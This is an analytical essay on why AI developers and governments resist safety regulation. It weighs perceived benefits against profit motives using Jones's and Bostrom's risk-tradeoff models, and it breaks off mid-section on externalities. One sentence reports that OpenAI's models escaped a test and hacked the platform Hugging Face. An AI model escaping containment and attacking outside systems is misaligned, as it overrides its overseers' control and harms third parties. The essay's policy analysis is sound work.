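# Resistance to AI safety regulation: perceived benefits or the profit motive

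## What is disputed, and how the two explanations differ

Safety regulation for artificial intelligence (AI) means binding rules, such as required testing, disclosure, audits, licences and liability, that aim to reduce severe harm from AI. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, often warn that their technology could cause a catastrophe. Some of the same companies have fought laws written to prevent one, and governments have behaved similarly. There are two main explanations for this resistance. The benefits explanation is that developers and politicians resist rules because they think AI's benefits to people are too large to give up or delay. The interest explanation is that they resist because the rules threaten their revenue, market position, funding or hold on office.

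Within about five weeks, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, both warned against taking too much risk and objected to a proposed safety rule. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council that AI companies should not take on "too much technological risk just because the benefits are too great", according to The Journal's *We will slow down as much as necessary*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, reported that he also called no level of catastrophic risk acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or at 0.1%. In August, OpenAI had objected to a Massachusetts proposal for independent reviews of catastrophic risk at least once every 120 days. Inconsistency between state laws "doesn't mean safer. It just means confusion", said Donnie Fowler, its head of US state policy, in Ryan (2026), *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts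 Readies Crackdown*. The company also warned that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that might protect against the risks the lawmakers feared.

These statements don't strictly contradict each other, because someone can want less risk and think that a given bill won't deliver it. OpenAI also doesn't oppose all regulation. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company asked California in August 2026 to strengthen SB 53, a safety law it had opposed, after its own models escaped a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Any explanation has to account for both the opposition and the support.

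### What counts as resistance

The plainest form of resistance is to oppose a bill outright, as OpenAI (2024) did in a letter to the California senator Scott Wiener about SB 1047, his bill on frontier models. A developer can also accept that some law will pass and press for a weaker text or a later start date for its duties. Delay is easy to overlook because the law stays in place, but its duties protect nobody until they take effect.

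A preference for voluntary pledges is harder to judge, because a company may pledge to do the same things a law would require. But no one outside the company has the power to enforce the pledge. OpenAI has promised to slow or stop the development of systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard, but it decides what "sufficiently" means. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that six technology executives, including OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, signed a voluntary safety agreement with President Trump in which they promised to work with independent auditors. A pledge of this kind counts as resistance when a company offers it in place of a binding rule, but not when the company also supports the rule.

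Another dispute concerns preemption, in which a national law or order overrides state laws on the same matter. Preemption improves safety if Congress replaces weak state laws with one strong standard, but it amounts to deregulation if Congress puts little in their place. Even Anthropic, the rival developer that has advocated stricter state rules, accepts some preemption. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, wrote that Congress should override state law on AI safety only if it passes "a very strong federal standard". *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, a post by thezvi, quotes his statement and objects that the draft bill Anthropic had circulated contained no such standard. The sensible comparison is between the proposed national rule and the strongest state rule it would override.

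It can also be unclear whether a company or someone in it is resisting regulation. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes rules that would "unduly constrain or delay AI development", while OpenAI executives were calling for federal safety rules. OpenAI describes the gift as personal. People in a company have different views and stakes, so attributing a single view to OpenAI is always a simplification, though often a usable one.

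### The kinds of rule

Disclosure rules require a developer to publish documents such as safety plans, catastrophic risk assessments or incident reports. OpenAI says in its public policy agenda that it supports state efforts to align around such laws in California, New York and Illinois.

An audit goes further by having an outsider check whether the developer does what it says. Illinois requires one a year, mostly to check whether a company follows its own safety guidelines and makes the disclosures the law requires. Under the Massachusetts proposal, outside evaluators would test the model itself for its potential to cause catastrophes that kill or seriously injure at least 50 people or do $1 billion or more in property damage, regardless of the developer's own guidelines. Fowler compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection that covers the brake lights and windshield wipers, and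 the Massachusetts reviews to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. A supporter of the bill could accept the comparison and reply that the danger lies in the model itself. Even so, Massachusetts could not use the findings to halt development.

A licence would give the authorities that power. The developer may not train or release a model until a regulator permits it, so the developer must show that the model is safe. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that US Senate negotiators discussed a milder approach in September 2026. The government would involve the federal courts when it wanted to block a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision there.

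Liability works mostly after the fact. SB 1047 would have required companies to take "reasonable care" that their models did not cause catastrophe, and those that failed to would have faced lawsuits and civil penalties, according to Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation*. Much of the damage from an AI disaster would be an externality, a cost that falls on people who did not make the decisions that caused it. Unlike the other rules, liability moves some of that cost back to the company.

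### Belief, weighing and action

The complaint that developers "ignore the risk" conflates three cases. A person may believe the probability of harm is low. They may accept that it is high but underweight the harm, giving it less weight in a decision than its probability and size warrant. Or they may rate the risk high, weigh it properly and still oppose a particular rule because it seems useless, too expensive or controlled by the wrong people.

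The 2024 letter appears to oppose state regulation without denying the risks of AI. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, treated chemical, biological and nuclear risks as serious enough to be matters of national security. He argued that federal agencies should therefore handle them, and that state regulators would compete for scarce experts and dilute the expertise available. His claim about experts is a factual one, and a person could agree with him without thinking AI is harmless.

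In *AI Risk Skepticism*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2021) defined AI risk denial as unwarranted doubt about the risk, but added that denial is often "implicit", in people who accept the science and fail to act on it. This pattern is real and probably common, but the word "denial" treats it as a problem of belief. These people may instead fail to act because of how they weigh the risk against other concerns, or because of what they think of a particular law.

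For the leading developers, low belief looks like the weakest candidate. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he gave as one reason that those who build AI sincerely think it could kill everyone before the decade is out, as Reuters reported. One departing researcher's impression is thin evidence about a whole industry, though Altman's speech points the same way. Politicians vary more. President Trump has dismissed warnings about AI as a "hoax", according to The Journal, and if he means it then he has no need to weigh anything. (He also told the UN that the technology would need close watching, so perhaps he doesn't entirely mean it.)

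Weighing is the hardest of the three to observe, because people state their beliefs and take actions but rarely say publicly how much weight they give to other people's deaths.

### One inequality, filled in differently

An actor, whether a company, an executive or a government, backs a rule when

**(fall in probability of harm) × (loss the actor counts) > (cost the actor counts)**

Under the benefits explanation, the actor weighs everyone's loss when regulation delays public benefits such as medicines, cheaper services or better cyber defences. Under the interest explanation, it weighs only its own share of the loss, in revenue or, for a politician, votes. The governor of Massachusetts, Maura Healey, was running for re-election and courting AI firms while her state's lawmakers considered the 120-day reviews, so a strict law could have harmed her own interests whatever it did for the public.

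A third view is sincere doubt. The doubter takes everyone's losses into account but expects the rule to leave the probability of harm about the same, because the danger seems remote or the rule seems badly aimed. In his letter, Kwon made the second kind of argument, quoting Congresswoman Zoe Lofgren's warning that companies might incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in California. California would then lose the products, but most of the risk to the world would remain.

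Suppose a disaster would cost the world $1 trillion, of which the developer would bear $100 billion, and a rule would lower the disaster's probability by one percentage point. The rule is worth $10 billion to an actor that counts everyone's loss and $1 billion to a developer that counts only its own. A doubter who counts everyone's loss but expects the rule to lower the probability by only a hundredth of a percentage point would value it at $100 million.

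| Cost to the developer | Cost to the public | Benefits explanation | Interest explanation | Sincere doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $0.5 billion | backs | opposes | opposes |
| $0.5 billion | $20 billion | opposes | backs | opposes |
| $2 billion | $20 billion | opposes | opposes | opposes |

The bottom row covers rules that would hurt both the developer and the public. Everybody opposes such a rule, so opposition to it isn't evidence of motive. Much of the public argument is about rules of this kind, or rules that opponents describe this way. For example, reviews that slow the release of a cybersecurity model would delay both a public benefit and revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to sell shares to the public, and Reuters notes that federal requirements could hurt the industry's profits if they slow new models. OpenAI's objection in Massachusetts therefore fits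 either explanation.

The two explanations lead to different predictions in the top two rows. A rule can hurt a developer more than the public, because a sale lost to a rival hurts the developer but leaves customers about as well off. Requiring developers to publish embarrassing test results might be such a rule, since it need not delay anything. Liability might be another, at least where it doesn't drive useful products off the market, because it makes the developer pay for losses that would otherwise fall on third parties. If a company opposes these rules as strongly as it opposes delays, that is evidence for the interest explanation. A rule can also hurt the public more than a large developer, for example if the developer already complies and the rule would drive free or small competitors out of business. The developer should oppose such a rule if it is motivated by public benefit and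 welcome it if it is motivated by revenue.

This last case is a form of regulatory capture, the shaping of rules or regulators to serve the regulated industry, either by weakening rules or by turning them against rivals. Because companies can use rules against rivals, their support for a rule doesn't prove that they want to serve the public. If a rule hurts a company's rivals more than the company itself, the cost term can become negative, and the company gains from the law even if the law makes nobody safer. Altman at least acknowledged this worry when he told the Security Council, as Stanciuc reported, that standards should not lock in incumbents. The same suspicion could also apply to Anthropic, which called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country".

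Neither explanation, in its simple form, easily accounts for Anthropic's position. Anthropic sells much the same kind of product as OpenAI and would face the same reviews, yet it supported the proposal while OpenAI and Google opposed it, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. If revenue explains the split, the costs must differ between the companies in some way that isn't obvious from outside. If public benefit explains it, the companies must have different estimates of the benefit or of how much the reviews would lower the risk.

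By Altman's own standard, no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable. If OpenAI means this, the harm from ordinary delay can't outweigh that risk, and the company should oppose a safety rule only when it thinks the rule fails to reduce the risk. OpenAI's argument about defensive cybersecurity models is an objection of this kind. Its argument about confusion would be one only if OpenAI also argued that untidy law makes AI more dangerous.

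The inequality breaks down when someone places an infinite value on what is at stake, as can happen with existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Yampolskiy remarked that even the tiniest probability, multiplied by an infinite value, seems to defeat the sceptic. By that reasoning, every rule with any effect at all passes. But an enthusiast who expects AI to deliver immortality can likewise assign an infinite cost to regulation, and comparing the two infinities settles nothing.

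A more practical difficulty is motivated reasoning, in which people reach the conclusion they have a stake in while sincerely believing they followed the evidence. An executive's interest in revenue then slightly raises their estimate of the public benefit, or lowers their estimate of what the rule would achieve, without ever being counted as a cost of the rule. The executive honestly reports a concern for patients who need new medicines, so asking about motives won't help, but comparing their estimates with those of people who have no money at stake might.

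### Motive and merit

Why people resist regulation is a separate question from whether they are right to, since a party with a stake in the outcome may still be right. OpenAI's revenue, for example, has no bearing on whether different state laws create confusion without adding safety. Answering that question requires reading the laws and looking at what compliance involves.

Conversely, a good argument may not motivate anyone. Suppose that delaying AI would cause many deaths by slowing medical research. A company could truthfully say so in every hearing and still have opposed the bill for commercial reasons. The argument is a cause of the company's opposition only if the company would change its position were the argument false. Public statements can't establish that, because a company that cares only about revenue has every reason to make the same statements as one that cares about patients.

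Motive matters when outsiders have to take someone's word. A developer knows things about its models that regulators cannot easily check, so its financial stake is a fair reason to trust its assurances less, but not to discount reasoning that anyone can inspect. Developers aren't the only ones with a stake. Yampolskiy disclosed at the end of his survey that he would benefit as a safety researcher if his field flourished, and that he had a further conflict of interest as a human being with a survival instinct.

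### Both explanations in the earlier literature

That survey appeared in 2021, before ChatGPT and before any of these bills. Yampolskiy sorted objections to AI risk into six groups and also asked why people hold them. The survey already contained the full interest explanation. He wrote that people whose careers, funding, reputation and stock options depend on unobstructed development find it very difficult to accept that their product may be unsafe and need government regulation. They reasonably fear that an early concession could make them less competitive or lead to a moratorium or an outright ban, and companies may also worry about legal liability. He cited as precedents the tobacco companies that assured the public cigarettes were safe and the oil companies that rejected concerns about the climate. He also called the sceptics ethical people, and he listed optimism bias and motivated reasoning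 alongside conflict of interest.

He gives the benefits explanation a single line. He lists, among objections left for later analysis, the claim that AI's risks are minuscule next to benefits such as immortality and free labour, "and so can be ignored". This imbalance is probably due in part to his advocacy for safety work. His evidence for the interest explanation is mostly analogy, plus one anecdote from his own experience. After he and a co-author published a paper on how someone could deliberately build a malevolent AI, senior researchers contacted them with concerns about its possible effect on the development and funding of AI research.

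Two years later, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) gave AI's perceived benefits more prominence in a longer survey, also titled *AI Risk Skepticism*. They described "denialists" as people who maintain that AI's benefits far outweigh any potential risks, and "skeptics" as people who accept some risk but doubt its extent. They were less consistent about motive. Their introduction promised to reveal the critics' motivations implicitly, but they later wrote that they could not in good faith say whether any sceptic had a hidden agenda, and advised readers to consider the question for both sides.

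## The case that AI's benefits are too large to give up

In 2021 Yampolskiy covered the argument from AI's benefits in a single line. Its supporters have since made it at length, and an economist and a philosopher have calculated how much danger the benefits would justify. On one set of assumptions, they would justify a 97% chance of human extinction. But these calculations mostly compare building advanced AI with never building it, and few safety rules would stop anyone from building it.

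### What supporters expect from AI

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) is the most detailed forecast. Its author, Dario Amodei, runs the frontier developer Anthropic and has worked in biology and neuroscience. He imagines the five to ten years after someone builds an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, with millions of copies each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Cells grow at their own pace and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, so he doesn't think the AI would transform the world overnight. But he argues that much of the progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, and that people could often have made these discoveries sooner. For example, biologists knew in the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but took another 25 years to see what they could do with it. Amodei guesses that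 AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, which would fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10.

He expects treatments for nearly all natural infectious diseases, a fall of perhaps 95% or more in cancer cases and deaths, prevention of Alzheimer's, cures for most mental illness and a human lifespan of about 150 years. He admits that he did not use a rigorous method to make the list.

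Amodei treats the size of these benefits as a reason to make AI safe, not as a reason to resist regulation. He writes that the risks are all that stands between humanity and a very good future. But he also thinks regulation can do great damage. In his view, rules or misplaced fears deprived the world of much of the value of nuclear power and supersonic flight, and regulators took nine months to approve mRNA vaccines for COVID that they arguably should have approved in about two.

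Unlike Amodei, Marc Andreessen treats AI's benefits as a reason to oppose regulation. He co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which helps fund Leading the Future. His June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* called AI quite possibly the best thing our civilisation has ever created (Shin, 2023). According to *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), an episode of his firm's podcast, The a16z Show, he thought that open markets rather than regulation should shape AI's future, and that fears of existential catastrophe were misplaced. That October, he wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that AI can save lives "if we let it" (Axios, *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause*, 2023). He also wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and called deaths that AI could have prevented, had its development not been blocked,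 "a form of murder" (Andreessen, 2023).

404 Media read Andreessen's argument as an attack on regulation and accused him of fighting a straw man. Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and what he would say about the lives that AI might end. Andreessen has a decent answer to the first question. Amodei's hopes depend on a general-purpose system that designs and runs experiments, not a specialised tool for analysing medical data, so a rule that holds back frontier models could hold back medicine even if no lawmaker wants that. The second question is harder for him, because if deaths from slow AI count, then deaths from AI count too, and someone has to compare them. Andreessen can skip the comparison only because he thinks the catastrophe won't happen. That makes him partly a sincere doubter about the risk, and means his argument doesn't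 need to depend much on the benefits.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) offers a better argument for people who take the risk seriously. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for warning about existential risk, still believes in that risk. By superintelligence he means, loosely, AI far more capable than people. He starts from the fact that about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. He compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a heart patient. The operation may kill the patient at once, but without it they have only months to live, and if it succeeds they gain many healthy years. The patient should therefore weigh the risk of surgery against what will happen without it. Bostrom prefers this to critics' common comparison with Russian roulette, because a person who declines to play roulette is safe, whereas everyone alive today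 will die if nothing changes.

### How much risk faster growth would justify

The economist Charles Jones worked out how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for economic growth. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposed that society runs advanced AI for T years. Consumption per person grows at rate g in each of those years, from c₀ to c₀e^(gT). Each year also brings a probability δ of human extinction, so humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). Society then chooses T to make expected wellbeing as large as possible:

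**e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))**

Here u(c) is the wellbeing, or utility, that a person gets from a year in which they consume c. Death counts as zero. (Jones also multiplies by the number of people and the length of the future, but both drop out, because everyone shares in the growth and everyone dies in the catastrophe.)

Now suppose society considers running the AI for one more year. With probability δ it loses everything, so the expected loss is δ × u(c). Consumption also rises by g × c, and each extra unit of consumption is worth u′(c), so the gain is g × c × u′(c). Dividing both by c × u′(c) puts them in terms of a year's consumption. The extra year is worthwhile when

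**δ × v(c) < g, where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)**

The quantity v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones values a year of life in the United States at around $250,000 and puts annual consumption per person at around $40,000, so v(c) is about 6. It rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying. Society should therefore use the AI until v(c) reaches g/δ, and then stop.

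Jones sets g, the growth rate under AI, at 10% a year, five times the usual American rate, to give AI the benefit of the doubt. If δ, the annual risk of extinction, is 1%, the expected loss of life from another year of AI is worth 6% of consumption, less than the 10% gained in growth, so society should start using it. When it should stop depends on how fast extra wealth loses its value. Under log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and v(c), the value of a year of life relative to consumption, rises only with the logarithm of consumption. Society should stop when v(c) has risen from 6 to 10, because the expected loss then equals the growth. Consumption must grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, to reach that point, which takes 40 years at 10% growth. On these assumptions, it's optimal to accept a chance of extinction over those 40 years of 1 − e^(−0.4),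 or about one in three.

With a risk aversion of 2, wellbeing approaches a ceiling as wealth grows. The value of a year of life rises much faster in this case, and a 57% increase in consumption brings it to 10.

| Risk aversion | Best length of use if δ is 1% | Rise in consumption | Total extinction risk | Best length of use if δ is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% | none |
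| 2 | 4.5 years | 57% | 4% | none |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 27% | 2% | none |

If the yearly risk of extinction (δ) is 2%, the first year brings a gain of 10% of consumption and a loss equivalent to 12%, so society should never start. The break-even point is a yearly risk of about 1.7% (10% divided by 6). Nobody can estimate the risk of extinction that precisely, and Jones describes his own two values as "completely made up".

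Growth alone is therefore a rather weak reason to take large risks. Jones considered an AI that makes everyone infinitely rich at once. With a risk aversion of 2, people should accept a one-time extinction risk of at most about 7% to get it. With log utility, they should accept any risk short of certain extinction, a result Jones finds unappealing. Governments may want growth for other reasons, but someone who opposes safety rules out of concern for the public needs a benefit whose value to people doesn't level off as wealth's does.

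### How much risk a longer life would justify

In Jones's second model, longer life justifies accepting a much larger risk from AI. Society decides once whether to adopt AI, which carries a one-time risk of extinction. Without AI, 1% of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. With a risk aversion of 2, society should accept a 4.9% risk of extinction if AI's only benefit is 10% growth, and a 29% risk if AI also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy to 200. With a risk aversion of 3, halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk from 1.9% to 26.5%.

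The jump is so large because extinction risk and ordinary mortality are, as Jones puts it, "in the same units". Both are chances of dying, so a person can trade one for the other. Jones discounts the future at 1% a year on top of the death rate. A life is then worth 1/0.02, or 50 years, without AI and 1/0.015, or about 67 years, with it. A gamble with a 25% chance of death and a 75% chance of the 67 years is worth the same 50 years, so longer life alone justifies a risk of about 25%. Faster growth justifies the rest.

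Bostrom makes the gain in lifespan much bigger. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. In rich countries about 0.07% of healthy people in their early twenties die each year, and if medicine could hold everyone at that rate, they would live another 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at launch. Launching it raises life expectancy if

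**(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40**

which holds whenever x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If success gave people only 60 years instead of 40, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. A lifespan of 150, as in Amodei's forecast, would leave a 33-year-old with 117 years and put the threshold at about 66%.

The result also holds if the medical benefits are much less certain. Suppose a successful launch has only a one-in-ten chance of bringing the 1,400 years and otherwise leaves lifespans unchanged. Expected remaining life after success is then 176 years, and the threshold is still about 77%. To answer Bostrom, a sceptic has to argue that radical life extension is extremely unlikely, or that people shouldn't add up years this way.

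The second reply has some merit. Bostrom himself observes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once, even though it would leave their expected remaining years unchanged. When he gives additional years less value, the acceptable risks fall, though not dramatically. Another problem is that in both models a 10% chance that everyone dies is exactly as bad as the certain death of 10% of people. Bostrom says in a footnote that his x could equally stand for the share of the population that dies at launch. By the same inequality, it would be worth killing nearly 97% of people for certain so that the rest could live for 1,400 years, which hardly anyone would accept. Jones notes that many people regard extinction as worse than the same expected number of deaths, and that this could lower the acceptable risk.

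### Launching later

Bostrom first compares launching now with never launching, then considers waiting while researchers make the technology safer. Each year of waiting lowers the risk of catastrophe, but some people die who would have lived to benefit from an earlier launch.

His formula for the best launch date implies that people should wait until the risk has fallen to

**(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)**

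where m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1 in 40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1 in 1,400) and r is the speed at which safety work reduces the risk. If researchers cut the risk by a tenth each year, this comes to about 19%. With a starting risk of 50%, people should wait about nine years to reach that level. From 20% they should wait about eight months, and from 15% they shouldn't wait at all. Very slow safety progress can also favour an early launch, because waiting then buys little.

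A 19% chance of extinction is a lot to accept at the end of the wait, and one of the assumptions behind it is questionable. To get an average of 40 more years from a constant death rate, Bostrom has to suppose that 2.5% of people die every year. His figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to only about 0.76% of 8.2 billion people a year, because most of today's population is nowhere near old age. The simple model therefore makes a short wait look about three times as costly as it is. With the actual death rate in the formula, people should launch at a risk of about 6% instead of 19%. (This overcorrects a little, since the people now alive would die faster as they aged.)

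Bostrom's more realistic models also favour some delay. In many of his scenarios, it's best to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental work, quickly and then pause for between a few months and a few years before full deployment. His motto for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Safety researchers can study only weaker systems until AGI exists, when they can examine it directly and use it to help them. Bostrom assumes that the risk then falls very fast for weeks or months, fairly fast for about another year, and slowly after that.

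Bostrom also models safety tests that a dangerous system is more likely to fail. With these tests, people can launch early if the system keeps passing and delay if it keeps failing, instead of fixing a launch date in advance. He adds that the tests are valuable only if those in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

A binding rule is one way to make sure that developers pause. Bostrom would rather see the leading developer pause voluntarily and use up its lead, because such a pause needs no enforcement and ends when a rival catches up. But he puts any current lead at a few months, and thinks fierce competition leaves less room for this kind of pause. A pause of a year or two would then need an agreement between developers or a government order. Bostrom doesn't draw that conclusion, and he worries a good deal about what governments would do with the power, but his own numbers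 point towards some kind of regulation at the end of development.

### From "do not forgo" to "do not regulate"

Bostrom's 97% is an argument against a permanent ban. Most of the rules developers have fought would, at worst, delay a model's release, and the number of deaths such a delay could cause is easy to bound. At 170,000 deaths a day, 15.3 million people die in 90 days, or about 0.19% of the 8.2 billion people alive. A 90-day delay therefore saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.19 percentage points. The table shows the same calculation for other delays.

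| Delay | Deaths during the delay | Break-even fall in extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | none |
| 30 days | 5.1 million | 0.06 percentage points |
| 90 days | 15.3 million | 0.19 percentage points |
| 1 year | 62 million | 0.76 percentage points |

These estimates are upper limits. They assume that AI would eventually prevent every death and that delaying one model by 90 days would delay every later cure by 90 days. Laboratory work and clinical trials might hold up the cures even if the model came out on time. Amodei thinks that radical transformation could still happen in five to ten years even with drug-approval delays of about a year.

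Whether a 90-day review is worthwhile then depends on how large the risk was before it. If the two figures from Altman's UN speech, 10% and 0.1%, are treated as chances of extinction, a review at 10% has to remove only about a fiftieth of the risk to save as many lives as the delay loses. At 0.1%, even a perfect review loses more lives than it saves, using the upper limit for deaths from the delay and counting only people now alive. People who agree entirely about AI's benefits can therefore disagree about the review because one of them thinks the danger is a hundred times larger. Even when the benefits are large, judging a rule requires an estimate of the risk and of how much the rule would reduce it.

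Opponents of regulation can reply that a 90-day delay won't stay at 90 days. Bostrom lists many ways for a pause to go wrong, and several also apply to milder rules. Badly designed regulation could produce paperwork that slows useful products and crowds out real safety work. Development could move to countries that care less about safety. A temporary measure could become permanent, because there will always be a reason to wait a little longer. Amodei's example of nuclear power makes this a serious concern. Someone who expects a short review to grow into a ban should assume it would do much more harm than the table shows.

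Still, this is a prediction about how institutions behave, so it needs its own evidence. It's also much more plausible for some rules than for others. Licensing gives the authorities the power to refuse, which they could use more and more often. A yearly audit delays little if the developer can keep working during it. Liability delays a model only if the developer holds it back for fear of lawsuits. A rule that makes developers publish their safety plans and test results need not delay anything, so on this account its only burden is staff time. If it does any good at all, a person who cares only about lives lost to delay should support it. They could still object that publication would give away secrets or help attackers, but that objection doesn't depend on the 170,000 deaths a day.

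### The living, the unborn and consent

The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, attacked Bostrom for counting only people alive today. Bostrom openly acknowledges this limit and leaves the interests of future generations for later work. Haggstrom calls the disclaimer a way of escaping blame, since Bostrom can disown the reckless conclusion while policymakers take it literally. That may be unfair to a philosopher who wants to examine one moral view at a time, but the conclusion depends heavily on which view he chooses. Extinction would prevent all future people from living, while a short delay would hardly affect them. If ten more generations of 8.2 billion people count as much as the present one, the 90-day review breaks even at a fall in risk of about 0.017 percentage points, roughly a tenth of the earlier figure. Bostrom himself cites his 2003 paper, which argued that very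 long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce existential risk.

Jones does include future generations, and one of his results seems to help the optimists. If AI brings wealth but not longer life, caring more about the future lowers the acceptable risk, eventually to zero. If AI also halves mortality, caring more about the future can raise the acceptable risk above 90%, because every later generation would live longer too. But here again the alternative is to go without AI forever. If society could instead spend ten years making AI safer and have the longer lives from then on, it would lose ten years of benefits out of a very long future and be more likely to have that future. Concern for future generations is therefore a good reason not to give up AI permanently, but a stronger reason not to rush it. Jones himself says that he leaves out safety research and that it may be best to delay until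 the risk can't go any lower.

A defender of Bostrom can say that voters and governments rarely give much weight to people who will live centuries from now, so counting only people alive today is closer to how governments make policy. This is probably true, but people can care less about distant generations and still care whether those generations exist.

Haggstrom also doubts that the living want what Bostrom assumes they want. He suggests that if ordinary people were asked what chance of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, they would think the question mad rather than answer 95%, or even 1%. He has no survey to support this. Bostrom replies in general terms that people can misjudge their own interests, and he cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year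 of life in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but their reluctance to give up more than a month makes it poor evidence that they would gamble the time they have left.

The comparison with surgery seems weakest on consent. A heart patient agrees to an operation on their own body, but a launch of superintelligence would affect everyone at once, including those who had refused. People's interests also conflict. Bostrom shows that old, sick and poor people should generally want an earlier launch than young and comfortable people. Haggstrom concedes that requiring everybody's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent. He could answer that people who die during a delay never agreed to the delay either. This is a fair point, because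 doing nothing isn't neutral when so many people are dying, but it only shows that somebody must decide on behalf of others. An elected legislature has a better claim to do that than a company's board does, so consent is a hard principle to appeal to for anyone who wants to keep legislators out.

People might also be able to live longer without superintelligence, since better medicine could come from human researchers or from specialised or less capable AI. Bostrom accepts that this would weaken the case for taking the risk of building superintelligence. He writes that if people became confident that the rate of ageing would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch AGI in 50 years' time, since most people could expect to be alive to see it. When he assumes that mortality collapses as soon as AGI becomes possible, the best pause gets longer, though not by much unless people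 discount the future very little.

Bostrom thinks such a breakthrough is more likely if AGI is decades away, and he treats it as a separate scenario without giving it a probability. This is a serious gap for policy. A government concerned about the 170,000 deaths a day could spend heavily on research into ageing or speed up clinical trials without risking extinction. It could also leave medical AI alone while regulating the most general systems. Each of these measures would reduce the harm from delaying superintelligence. They would work more slowly than Bostrom hopes superintelligence would, perhaps much more slowly, but they belong among the options.

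### From a good argument to a motive

Bostrom and Jones calculate what a planner who gives everyone's interests equal weight should do. They offer no evidence about why a particular executive, investor or senator opposes a bill, and Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. His analysis does show that a thoughtful person could accept a high risk of catastrophe and still want to go ahead, so opposition to a ban or a long pause isn't proof of greed or ignorance. It doesn't show whether many people in AI companies and governments reason this way.

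A strong belief in AI's benefits doesn't necessarily lead a company to resist safety regulation. Anthropic's chief executive has described those benefits more lavishly than almost anyone else in the industry, yet the company supported the Massachusetts reviews that OpenAI and Google opposed. Such a belief can also lead to support for regulation, because a person who expects wonderful things from AI has more to lose from a disaster that ends its development.

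In Jones's model, poor people should be the most willing to accept risk for the sake of growth, because they have the most to gain from extra consumption, and rich people should be much more cautious. But the best-known case against slowing down comes from a billionaire, Andreessen. He may be thinking of other people's poverty or hoping for a longer life, or he may simply consider AI safe. People who feel that a technology is beneficial tend to judge it less risky, whether or not they have money in it. His firm's investments are another possible reason, and nothing in the manifesto shows which of these explanations is right.

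Haggstrom adds glory and ambition to public benefit and profit as possible motives. He suspects that Amodei presses ahead more for these reasons than for commercial ones, and he worries that Bostrom's paper will make it easier for Amodei to justify this to himself. His evidence, the heroic tone of Amodei's later essay on AI's risks, is weak. Bostrom also mentions glory, profit and influence in a footnote as reasons some people might want AGI sooner than their other interests would warrant. Such a person could sincerely cite the dying patients while being moved mainly by the wish to be the one who saves them.

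How people respond to rules that cause little delay is better evidence of whether lost time is their real objection. Lawmakers can write such rules. Inspectors could start testing a model during training, and the law could let the developer release it after a deadline unless inspectors have found a specific danger. Legislators could exempt narrow medical tools and put an expiry date on the rule so that a short review can't become a permanent ban. They could reserve longer delays for the period just before the deployment of a potentially catastrophic system, when Bostrom expects delay to improve safety the most. Someone who opposes regulation because 170,000 people die every day should find most of this acceptable, and should also be lobbying for faster clinical trials.

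## The case that the profit motive decides

A company that counts only its own gains and losses can believe that its product might kill millions of people and still oppose a rule that would make the product safer. Economists have long explained pollution this way, and several have applied the same reasoning to AI. In their models, firms that fully understand the danger can still go ahead, because other people would bear most of the harm or because a rival would go ahead without them.

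### Harm that falls on other people

In an example with invented figures, a firm can launch a model that will bring it $100 billion and the public another $200 billion. The model also has a 1% chance of causing $50 trillion of harm. The firm would go bankrupt long before it paid for that much damage, so its loss is assumed to be at most $1 trillion.

For the firm, the launch is worth $100 billion minus 1% of $1 trillion, or +$90 billion, so it launches. For society as a whole, including the firm, the launch is worth $300 billion minus 1% of $50 trillion, or −$200 billion.

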